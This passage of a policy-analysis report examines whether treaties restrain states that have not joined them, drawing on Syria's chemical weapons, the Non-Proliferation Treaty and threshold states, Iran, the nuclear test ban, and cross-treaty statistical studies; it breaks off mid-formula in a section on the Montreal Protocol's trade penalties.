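In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention, and nine months later it left the mine ban treaty. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) lists looser American rules on mines alongside new steps on cluster munitions. A government that stops caring about one of these norms seems likely to stop caring about the other.

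### Syria and chemical weapons

The stigma against chemical weapons is much older than the one against mines. Syria shows how a treaty can affect a state that first stays out and later joins but does not comply. It stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the treaty's first 16 years in force and built up a large arsenal, mainly to deter Israel. It had, however, accepted the older Geneva Protocol, which bans using chemical weapons in war. In July 2012 a foreign ministry spokesman said that Syria would use such weapons only against outside attackers and never against its own people.

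On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, and Syria blamed the rebels. The United States prepared air strikes. On 14 September, Syria acceded to the Convention under a disarmament plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated.

The timing of Syria's accession indicates coercion. Syria had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention while 189 other states joined, then acceded 24 days after the attack that prompted the American threat. But the stigma against chemical weapons helped to produce that threat. By 2013, bombs, shells and bullets had killed far more Syrians than gas had, and the United States had not threatened to attack over those deaths. A year earlier, President Obama had singled out chemical weapons as what would change his mind about intervening.

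The treaty also made the threat more useful by supplying definitions, deadlines and a trained inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Without these, Washington and Moscow would have had to design a disarmament system in the middle of a war.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that they had all been destroyed. Yet international investigators found that government forces had used chlorine three times in 2014 and 2015 and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A later OPCW team attributed further attacks to government forces, including one with chlorine at Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. Syria denied all of these attacks. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

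The formal chain gives a non-compliant party no credit, which is wrong in Syria's case. Syria cheated, but it couldn't use the sarin ingredients that others had already destroyed. It came to rely more on chlorine, an industrial chemical that states don't have to declare but may not use as a weapon. Chlorine is much less deadly than sarin and harder to trace. Lost stocks and a lower chance of exposure explain the switch better than respect for the norm does.

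Syria's denials are weak evidence of stigma, because admitting an attack could have brought air strikes. The United States struck a Syrian air base after Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after Douma. Russia's conduct is stronger evidence, because it faced no threat of force and still never argued that chemical weapons were acceptable. It defended Syria by disputing the facts and blocking investigators. That looks like stigma, although it affected Russia's statements much more than Syria's actions.

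If coercion worked, Syria should have used chemical weapons less when the threat of strikes was greater. The record fits this only loosely. Chlorine attacks did begin within a year of the disarmament deal, once the danger of strikes had receded, but the 2017 strike didn't prevent the Douma attack. The investigators have attributed no attack after Douma to the government, but by then it was winning the war and had less reason to use gas.

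The 1,300 tonnes destroyed were also not everything Syria had. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in, and the OPCW suspected that more than 100 sites remained, several times the number the old government had declared. An estimate of the Convention's benefit in Syria therefore has to be lower than the 1,300 tonnes alone would suggest, to account for what stayed hidden. A forecast for another state has to be lower still, because nobody may threaten force. If a credible threat follows one violation in ten, the expected benefit is about a tenth of what Syria's case suggests.

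## Nuclear weapons: threshold states and the test ban

Nuclear weapons are worth far more to a frightened government than mines, yet few states have them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them in the 1970s, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* recalls. Four states had them then and nine have them now, although dozens have the money and skill to build them. A *threshold state* is one that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not. Supporters of the NPT often say a norm against the spread of these weapons restrains such states.

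Most threshold states are parties to the NPT. Japan, for example, complies by not building nuclear weapons, and the formal chain counts this in C whether Japan acts out of principle, fear or habit. Crediting the norm separately would count the same restraint twice. The formal chain leaves out only the restraint of states outside the treaty and of parties that break its rules but do not build nuclear weapons.

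No threshold state is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Sudan, the only other UN member outside the treaty, has no nuclear industry. Evidence that the norm restrained non-parties therefore has to come from earlier decades, when more states capable of building a bomb were outside the treaty, or from how the nuclear-armed non-parties have behaved.

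### What else keeps states from building the bomb

A calculating government uses mines when their benefit B exceeds p × s, the chance of exposure times the penalty. The bomb is also slow and expensive to build, so a government has to weigh K, the cost of building it, as well. It builds when

B > K + p × s

A norm raises s through stigma, and it may lower B if leaders stop thinking that the bomb brings prestige. But a protective ally also lowers B, export controls raise K, inspections raise p, and sanctions or threats of attack raise s. Suppose B is 100, K is 30, p is 50% and s is 100. Then K + ps is 80, which is less than B, so the government builds. If stigma adds 50 to s, K + ps rises to 105 and the government doesn't build. Without the stigma, it would also hold back if an ally's guarantee cut B to 75, and outsiders would see the same result.

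West Germany ratified the NPT only in 1975. It held back from building a bomb during the treaty's first five years even though it was not a party, and the American security guarantee is enough to explain why. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the United States committed itself in the early 1960s to keeping a sizeable force in West Germany more or less permanently. Any step towards a West German bomb would have put that commitment at risk, and the American secretary of state thought the Soviet Union might treat such a step as grounds for war.

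Cameron also argues that the NPT grew out of the two superpowers' shared interest in keeping the bomb from others, which China's first test in 1964 made urgent. If the superpowers would have pressed their allies not to build the bomb even without the treaty, then this shared interest caused both the treaty and the restraint. CSIS cites Coe and Vaynman's formal model of this collusion, but notes that the treaty has outlasted the Cold War by decades and that Argentina, Brazil, China and France all joined after the Cold War ended.

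The treaty does bring inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. These work with or without a norm, but they have also failed. After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators found that Iraq, an NPT party, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of highly enriched uranium, and may have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA then tightened its rules, but it still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

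Sanctions are hard to judge because when the threat of them works, they are never imposed. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that since the 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. As a result, the United States has mostly imposed sanctions on the governments least likely to give in.

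Export controls can restrain a state that never joined the treaty. After India's first nuclear explosion in 1974, supplier states formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have refused to sell reactors and fuel to most non-nuclear states that don't accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. This indirect effect works through supply, so it doesn't depend on the buyer accepting the norm.

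### Eight likely builders

Researchers who study only famous cases of restraint will overestimate the norm's effect, so it helps to start from a list of potential nuclear states made before the outcomes were known. In the early 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara thought that seven states besides West Germany might soon acquire nuclear weapons, according to Cameron.

| State | What it did | American treaty ally | Joined the NPT |
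|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Never built the bomb | Yes | 1973 |
| Japan | Never built the bomb | Yes | 1976 |
| West Germany | Never built the bomb | Yes | 1975 |
| Sweden | Gave up its programme in the 1960s | No | 1970 |
| China | Tested in 1964 | No | 1992 |
| India | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | No | Never |
| Israel | Built bombs without announcing them | No | Never |
| South Africa | Built six bombs, then dismantled them | No | 1991 |

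The four states that never built the bomb had all joined the treaty by 1976, and none of the four that built it had. But the table would look the same if states simply joined once they had decided against the bomb. Whether a state had an American alliance predicts seven of the eight outcomes, and the alliances came before membership. The exception is Sweden, which had no American alliance and did not build the bomb.

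### What the statistics measure

Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 statistical studies of the NPT. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS. The studies are not independent, because they cover the same few weapons programmes. Most of those programmes were secret, and researchers disagree about when some of them began or ended. Coding two or three programmes differently can change a study's result.

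In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for the selection effect by matching, as Simmons and Hopkins did for the IMF. They paired each country-year (one country in one year) inside the treaty with one outside it that was about equally likely to be inside, then ran a regression on the matched sample. They estimated that states outside the treaty had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, compared with 1.14% for states inside.

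If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of pursuing the bomb at some point would be

outside: 1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

inside: 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The ten-year figures are probably too high, especially the first. The calculation treats each year as independent, but programmes last for years, and a state that has gone ten years without starting one is less likely than average to start in the eleventh. It is also much easier to pursue a bomb than to get one.

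Matching can't account for how much a government secretly wants the bomb, so Fuhrmann and Lupu also ran sensitivity tests. An unmeasured factor might make states both less likely to join the treaty and more likely to seek the bomb, and these tests measure how strong that factor would have to be to explain away the treaty's apparent effect. According to CSIS's summary, it would have to be quite strong.

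Suppose, for illustration, that the treaty has no effect, and that keen states have a 20% chance of pursuing the bomb in any year while the rest have a 1% chance. To produce rates of 6.65% and 1.14%, about 30% of the matched outsiders would have to be keen, against less than 1% of the matched parties. That is a large imbalance to remain after matching, so membership probably has some effect. A smaller imbalance could still account for a good part of the gap.

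However well the matching worked, the study estimates the effect of membership. That effect belongs in C, where the formal chain already counts it. The study can't show how the treaty affected non-parties, because they are the comparison group. Suppose that without the NPT, outsiders would have pursued the bomb at 9% a year because nobody would have controlled exports. The treaty would then have reduced pursuit among non-parties by 2.35 percentage points, and the study would not detect this. The 9% is hypothetical, and no statistical study offers a better figure.

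### States that chose restraint

Case histories can examine motives, which the statistics can't. Sauerteig (2019), in *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, sorts the possible motives into security, norms, economics and status. The best-known attempt to isolate the role of norms is Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), which studies Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. Rublee accepts that security matters but argues that it leaves too much unexplained. She uses social psychology to distinguish leaders who came to believe that the bomb was undesirable, leaders who still wanted it but feared the social consequences, and leaders who followed a country they admired. Leaders who hold back only because they fear the social consequences may change course when those consequences become less severe.

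Sweden did serious nuclear weapons research from the 1940s but signed the NPT in 1968. Rublee argues that Sweden decided against building a bomb because it was becoming a leading advocate of disarmament, and its leaders could hardly campaign against nuclear tests while preparing one. The security explanation is that Swedish officers came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and other conventional forces, and that Sweden could expect American help against a Soviet attack even without an alliance. Both explanations could be true. In either case, Sweden made the decision before the NPT entered into force, so the treaty could have influenced it only through its negotiation.

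Soon after China's first nuclear test, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō privately told the Americans that Japan should have the bomb too. By the end of the 1960s, his government had publicly renounced nuclear weapons, and a secret study had concluded that Japan could build them but would become isolated and gain little security. The fear of isolation fits Rublee's theory. The study's reasoning also supports the security explanation, that Japan could give weight to isolation only because the United States had promised to defend it.

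Egypt is the most relevant case here because it stayed outside the treaty for its first eleven years, signing in 1968 but ratifying only in 1981. Between those dates it fought a war with Israel, which it believed was building the bomb, and it had no nuclear ally it could fully rely on. A theory based on security alone predicts an Egyptian weapons programme. Instead, Egypt joined Iran in 1974 in proposing a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Rublee sees this as evidence of social pressure, and Egypt is probably her strongest case.

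But Egypt was also poor, its army needed rebuilding after 1967, and its nuclear industry consisted of one small research reactor. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) argues that governments that depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would drive both away. President Sadat opened Egypt's economy in the 1970s and made peace with Israel in 1979. Ratification also helped Egypt buy foreign reactors. The norm may have tipped the balance, but K was very high and B was falling.

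### The states that never joined

The norm did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan from building the bomb, but it did seem to influence how they presented their weapons. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion and waited 24 years before testing again and declaring itself a nuclear power. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb and says it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Pakistan denied having a weapons programme until 1998, when it tested within weeks of India.

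These evasions seem to reflect stigma, but they also had practical uses. Under American law, countries that acquired the bomb risked losing American aid, on which Israel and Pakistan both depended. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor declare its weapons, and the United States then stopped pressing it to join the NPT. Israel's silence may still have been valuable, because its neighbours could avoid responding to an unannounced weapon. Egypt's restraint might have been much harder to sustain after an Israeli test.

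India's conduct since 1998 shows the supply channel more clearly. In 2005 it promised the United States that it would continue its moratorium on testing and put its civilian reactors under inspection. In return, the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its trade ban for India in 2008. Because India wanted uranium and reactors, it accepted part of the treaty's system without joining. Critics objected that imported fuel for power stations would free Indian uranium for bombs, which would be a form of leakage.

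The treaty also provoked India. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested before 1967, so India could join only by giving up its weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He complained that the parties' 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely had made the five powers' monopoly permanent. China gave India a strong security motive, so resentment of the treaty was probably not decisive, but it made the tests popular. Pakistan mostly followed India. It offered to join the NPT if India did, which fits a weapon meant mainly to counter India's. A Pakistani network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

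At least four other states with nuclear ambitions or a substantial nuclear industry spent a decade or more outside the NPT: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. All four later joined, and none has the bomb. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons before joining. President de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation, which required joining the NPT, among other things. He also no longer faced Cuban troops in Angola, and his government was about to negotiate an end to white rule. Argentina and Brazil made peace with each other after their military governments fell.

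Of these seven non-parties, three kept nuclear weapons and four turned away from them. Each of the four had good reasons apart from the norm, and it would be hard to argue that the norm was decisive for more than one or two of them. Because all four eventually joined, any effect on them as non-parties was temporary under the formal chain, and their later restraint counts as compliance.

### Iran

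Iran is an NPT party that broke the treaty's rules but stopped short of building a bomb. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran has always denied. It later enriched uranium to 60%, technically a short step from the 90% needed for weapons. The IAEA last put its stockpile of 60% uranium at 440.9 kg, enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Yet the IAEA saw no evidence of a structured weapons programme, according to Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

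For over twenty years, Iran stopped short of building a nuclear weapon. Its leaders called such weapons un-Islamic, so a norm may have restrained them. But a calculating government would also stay just below the threshold if it wanted the option of a bomb and expected to be attacked for building one.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June 2026 the IAEA's board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information and access from Iran, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Stephanie Liechtenstein,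 2026). In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, but it reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume them once conditions allow. Meanwhile its politicians argued about leaving the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on the debate in parliament. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reported that members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had joined the calls for a rethink. On 23 November the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reported in *Fars* (2026) that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, had said parliament would quickly pass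 a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

Iran's caution about leaving the treaty is better evidence of fear than of commitment to the norm, since giving notice of withdrawal could provoke another attack. Its experience may also change what other threshold states do, though it isn't obvious how. They could conclude that enriching uranium to 60% invites bombing and stay further from the threshold. Or they could notice that Iran admitted inspectors for decades and was bombed, while North Korea expelled them, built the bomb and has not been attacked. Iran has complained to the IAEA about the confidentiality of inspection data. If governments come to believe that inspections help attackers choose targets, then inspections, the feature of the treaty that did most to raise p, would become a reason to stay out.

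### The test ban that never took effect

The formal chain gives the CTBT no value, because the treaty has never entered into force. Yet states have tested nuclear weapons only ten times since it opened for signature, compared with about 40 times a year in the five decades before. India and Pakistan conducted two tests each in 1998, counting near-simultaneous explosions as one test, and North Korea conducted six between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty, and no signatory has acknowledged a test since signing.

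Comparing 40 tests a year with one every three years flatters the treaty, because testing had already collapsed before 1996. The usual tallies for the last years are:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | Britain | France | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| 1991 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 1992 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1993 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
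| 1994 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1995 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 1996 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The states responsible for most of the world's nuclear tests had stopped testing at least four years before the treaty opened for signature. Peace and Health Blog dates a moratorium by the United States, Russia, France and Britain to 1992, though France resumed testing for a last series in 1995 and 1996. The Cold War had ended, and the US Congress had voted to suspend testing. The prospect of a treaty also played a part, because the same law made a worldwide ban by September 1996 an American goal.

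The treaty's apparent effect depends on how much testing one assumes would have happened without it. If testing had continued at 40 a year, states would have carried out about 1,200 tests since 1996. If only China had kept testing, at its 1993–1996 pace of seven tests in four years, there would have been about 50. The second assumption is much more reasonable, but even that pace may be too high, because China and France were both hurrying to finish testing before the ban, which raised the totals for those last years.

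The approaching ban may also have hastened India's tests. Indian officials resented that the treaty could not take effect until 44 named states, including India, ratified it, a condition that seemed designed to pressure them into joining. If India expected that pressure to grow, it had a reason to test first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty covers civilian explosions as well as military ones, so it would also have ruled out the justification India gave for its 1974 test.

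Computer simulation is another possible reason for the long pause in testing. American laboratories now check their warheads with computer models, non-nuclear experiments and data from over 1,000 past tests. This explains how the United States could go on without testing, but not why it stopped, since the simulation programme mostly came later. Officials built that programme partly to win the laboratories' support for the treaty. Simulation explains much less about China, which had conducted only 45 tests and has since been enlarging its arsenal. China has probably given up more by not testing than any other recognised nuclear power.

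Fear that the United States would test in return could explain China's restraint, but other nuclear states might gain from a general return to testing. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed testing, others would follow and could catch up on American nuclear knowledge. A state in that position has less reason to fear a general resumption than to fear the blame for starting it. That blame comes from the norm against testing, so China's record is some of the better evidence that the test ban has restrained a state it doesn't legally bind. The argument is weaker if China has been testing in secret, or if it fears Indian tests more than it values its own.

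### The threat to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War to begin nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. It was unclear what he meant. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads, and Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements from the vice president and the defense secretary didn't settle the question.

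American officials have since accused China and Russia of very low-yield testing. The most specific claim is that China set off a small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for the treaty, reports in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the CTBTO's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive, and that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. Russian officials blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the newspaper Kommersant that describes the voluntary moratorium as now in doubt. According to Kimball, the United States had not resumed explosive testing by October 2026, nearly a year after the order.

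If the Chinese test happened, the norm against testing led China to hide the test but did not prevent it. One very small explosion in 24 years would be far less testing than China was doing before 1996, and weapons designers learn less from small hidden tests than from large open ones. But a secret test by a signatory also gives its rivals a reason to resume testing. The phrase "on an equal basis" makes the accusation such a reason, so an unproven violation could end the moratorium as easily as a proven one.

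The CTBT's failure to enter into force matters most when a small test is suspected. Small explosions are hard to detect, especially if they are muffled by being set off in a large underground cavity (*decoupling*). The United States recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such a test, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Once in force, the CTBT would allow inspectors to visit a suspected site at short notice. Until then, they can't visit China's test site at Lop Nur unless China invites them. Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime, an idea that some governments dismissed as premature when campaigners raised it in 2005.

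## What studies across many treaties find

The histories of mines and nuclear weapons support only rough guesses about indirect effects. Knowing how often non-parties typically change their conduct, across hundreds of treaties, would make it easier to value a new treaty, but nobody seems to have estimated this. Researchers have mostly studied how treaties affect their own parties, though a few of their studies offer indirect evidence about non-parties.

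### The average effect on parties

In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada published in *PNAS* the largest review so far of whether treaties achieve what their drafters intended. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

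Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one of four design features associated with better results in this second group. The other three were complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules.

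Hoffman and the health researcher John-Arne Røttingen had reached a similar conclusion in 2015. *Assessing the Expected Impact of Global Health Treaties* reviewed 90 evaluations and found that treaties consistently succeed in economic matters but consistently fail to bring social progress. The 2022 review probably includes most of those 90 evaluations, so the two reviews aren't independent.

Both reviews are evidence about C (the parties' compliance) and E (the effect of the rules) in the formal chain. Such studies usually compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not, or the same states before and after joining. The poor average result for security treaties is therefore a reason to be modest about C × E in a new one. It is weak evidence about indirect effects, because comparing parties with non-parties misses any restraint the treaty caused in both groups.

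The reviews don't provide a figure for E either. To combine outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, Hoffman's team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). An estimated cut of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 has a z-statistic of 2, as does an estimated cut of 20 points with a standard error of 10. The pooled result therefore shows how reliably researchers detect an effect, not how large it is.

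Some of the results are also hard to believe. Among the studies of social and civil liberties, two of the largest intended effects are from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which seems to have reduced child labour and made migration to new members easier. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks found that trade membership appears to affect unrelated outcomes like these far too often. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including more child labour. But every UN member except the United States has joined that convention, so researchers have almost no non-parties to compare with and must rely on differences in when states joined.

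One way to include non-parties is to measure the whole world at once. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compares global cigarette consumption before and after states adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003. Consumption kept falling at about the same rate as before. Compared with forecasts from earlier trends, adults in rich countries smoked less and adults in poorer countries smoked more. That could be a kind of leakage, if tobacco companies shifted their marketing to poorer countries, or it could reflect rising incomes. A worldwide total includes all of a treaty's indirect effects but can't separate them from everything else that changed.

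The most encouraging result in the 2022 review is that studies found the largest effects when states signed a treaty, much smaller ones at ratification and none at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than its legal force does. If so, a treaty like the CTBT could achieve a good deal without ever entering into force. Another explanation, less favorable to treaties, is that governments sign when they are already changing course, which is roughly what von Stein found at the IMF.

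### Pressure on governments outside a court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It can prosecute crimes committed on the territory of states that have joined its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, or by their nationals. The UN Security Council can also refer cases in states that have not joined to the court, as it did with Sudan and Libya.

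In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) studied whether the court deters governments from killing civilians. They counted the civilians that government forces intentionally killed each year from 1989 to 2011 in 101 countries that had fought a civil war since 1945. By 2011, 52 of these countries had ratified the Rome Statute. After controlling for factors such as regime type and ongoing war, they estimated that a government that would otherwise have killed 100 civilians in a year would kill about 53 if it had ratified (95% confidence interval roughly 32 to 89).

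Jo and Simmons also tested two channels that could in principle reach a non-party: dependence on foreign aid and growth in the number of human rights organisations. More aid and more organisations were associated with fewer killings in countries that had ratified, but neither made a clear difference in countries that had not. Pressure seems to have worked mainly when critics could point to a promise the government had made, which weakens the case that a treaty will restrain non-parties through their donors or their own citizens.

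However, the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the tables. The aid data end in 2004, two years after the court opened, and the figures on human rights organisations cover only 1998 to 2007. Jo and Simmons filled in the missing years with statistical estimates.

Jo and Simmons come closest to estimating the court's indirect effect directly when they look at its activity worldwide. They averaged the number of examinations, investigations and arrest warrants that prosecutors had announced over the previous three years, and tested whether governments killed fewer civilians when that average was higher. They estimated that one more action a year would reduce killings by 43%. The average was the same for every government in the sample, so the estimate includes non-parties, but Jo and Simmons don't report a separate result for them.

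It is also unclear what the number measures. The models include a separate term for each year, and a variable with the same value for every country in a given year can't be separated from a full set of these terms. The software has to drop some of the terms, and the estimate depends on which ones it drops. Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues had a related problem with their count of mine ban ratifications.

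OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities count on politics first* critiques an earlier draft that put the effect of ratification at 60%. It argues that governments that expected to need atrocities had good reason not to join. None of Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria joined. The court's cases against Sudanese and Libyan officials didn't stop the killing there, but neither country was a party, so those failures don't count against the estimate for ratification. Jo and Simmons got similar results after matching similar countries, but matching can't account for whether a ruler privately expects to need mass violence.

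Rebels are an unusual case because the court gains jurisdiction over them when their government ratifies, even without their consent. Jo and Simmons first found that ratification made no difference to how many civilians rebels killed, but published a correction (Jo and Simmons 2017) after another researcher noticed duplicate entries in the data. In the corrected results, rebels who would have killed 100 civilians kill about 171 if the government has ratified, with an interval of roughly 109 to 267. If this estimate and the one for governments were both right, ratification would increase total civilian killings wherever rebels had been killing more than about two-thirds as many civilians as the government.

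Selection could also explain this, since a government that faces brutal rebels has more reason to bring in the court. But Gleditsch and colleagues found a similar pattern with mines, which rebels used more when the government they were fighting had joined the ban. These two studies of different treaties suggest that binding one side of a conflict can make the other side behave worse.

### When one state's decision moves another

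A treaty can also affect non-parties by leading them to join. Campbell, Marrs and colleagues, in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics*, modelled how each state's ratifications between 1972 and 2000 affected other states' chances of ratifying the same treaties. The study covers 198 environmental agreements, according to the Mershon Center's *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019).

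The main example is the 1992 UN climate convention. In the model, Russia had about a 40% chance of ratifying by 2000 if the United States did not, and about 85% if it did. US ratification also made Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay more likely to join. None of them had a strong direct link to the United States, but its influence reached them through other states. However, states were less likely to ratify once others on their continent had done so, perhaps because they could enjoy cleaner air and water without contributing. The Mershon Center reports that this negative influence was much less common than positive influence.

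Campbell and colleagues say that their results are correlations, and some look like coincidences. One of the strongest positive links runs from Cape Verde to Botswana, and in the model, American ratification of the climate convention raised Brazil's chance of joining the Mine Ban Treaty. With 186 states there are more than 34,000 possible one-way links, so a search for them will probably find some that aren't real.

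Even if this effect is real, it would work by changing S, the share of the risk under the parties' control, which the formal chain already includes. In the worked example from the start, S was 60% and the treaty was worth 0.42 percentage points. Suppose one state controls 10% of the risk and another's ratification raises its chance of joining from 40% to 85%. The expected S then rises by 4.5 points and the treaty's value to about 0.45. Adding this increase would double-count it if the chosen S already allows for followers. Joining also doesn't necessarily change a state's conduct. The climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, so Russia gave up little by joining.

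In *Before Ratification*, Baccini and Urpelainen (2014) found that developing countries entering trade agreements with rich countries adopted emission standards for cars between signing and ratification. They argue that a government can help get an agreement ratified in the other country by adopting policies that please groups whose support matters there. Studies that only measure changes after ratification would miss these effects.

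Under this report's definition, such a government is a non-party, so its new standards are an indirect effect, and they could remain even if the agreement never took effect. But the effect depends on the government wanting to join and needing its partner's approval. The result can't be extended to states that have decided to stay out, because they neither want to join nor need a partner's approval.

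Enforcement against one state can also influence others. A World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling formally applies only to the governments in the dispute, but other members can follow the case as third parties. *Shining Light on Regulatory Policies* (Davis and Li 2023) tests whether following a case this way makes governments more open about their own regulations, which WTO members must report to each other. Using 78,683 notices from 135 countries, it compares changes in reporting between third parties and matched, similar members.

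After their first dispute over technical standards, third parties filed 28.5% to 58.8% more notices about them than the matched countries did. That is roughly two to five more a year, since the average member filed about eight. Results for food safety were similar. The governments accused in the disputes didn't report more, and the complainants reported more only in the first year. Davis and Li think third parties learn how the rules work and become more convinced that others will enforce them.

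All of these governments belong to the WTO, so the spillover extends beyond the parties to a dispute but not beyond the treaty's members, and it shows up in C. A government that files more notices may also just be regulating more, and Davis and Li can't tell whether the new regulations comply with WTO rules. The study supports the more limited claim that punishing one violation can improve the conduct of members that only observed the dispute. A state outside the WTO can't face a complaint there, so it has less reason to pay attention.

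### Few rewards for joining

If states care about status, joining a respected treaty should bring some reward. Many scholars have assumed that it does and have used this to explain why governments with bad human rights records ratify human rights treaties. *Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons, 2014) tested this assumption by looking for increases in foreign aid, trade and investment agreements, and public praise around the time states ratified four human rights commitments, including the Convention against Torture. It found almost no evidence of any of these increases.

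This counts against the status channel, because a government that gains no aid, trade or praise by joining loses none by staying out. It also undermines Poirier and Hoffman's suggestion that the children's rights convention did harm because repressive governments signed it to win diplomatic rewards.

But status could involve more than rewards for joining. Nielsen and Simmons point out that donors can see how governments actually treat people and sometimes respond to that. When the US Congress restricted aid in 1975, for example, it commissioned its own reports on countries' human rights practices instead of relying on which treaties they had ratified. A government judged on its conduct could suffer for breaking a norm whether or not it had joined the treaty, and Nielsen and Simmons didn't test that. Their result also doesn't contradict Petrova's account of the mine ban, in which campaigners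 used praise to win over early joiners, because human rights treaties had no comparable campaign to praise the first states to sign.

The status channel therefore has little statistical support, and neither Fuhrmann and Lupu's work on the NPT nor Schmidt's on treaty exits adds any.

### A penalty written into the treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-parties because its negotiators worried that firms would move production to countries that stayed out. From 1990 parties could not import the gases from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the gases to them. The ban on imports from non-parties also extended to products that contain the gases, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-parties that could show they were following the treaty's limits were exempt.

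This works without any shame. Suppose that giving up the gases would cost a government 10 units, that its trade in the gases and the products containing them is worth 30, and that it loses the share of that trade that it does with parties. If parties make up a share s of its market, it does better to comply when

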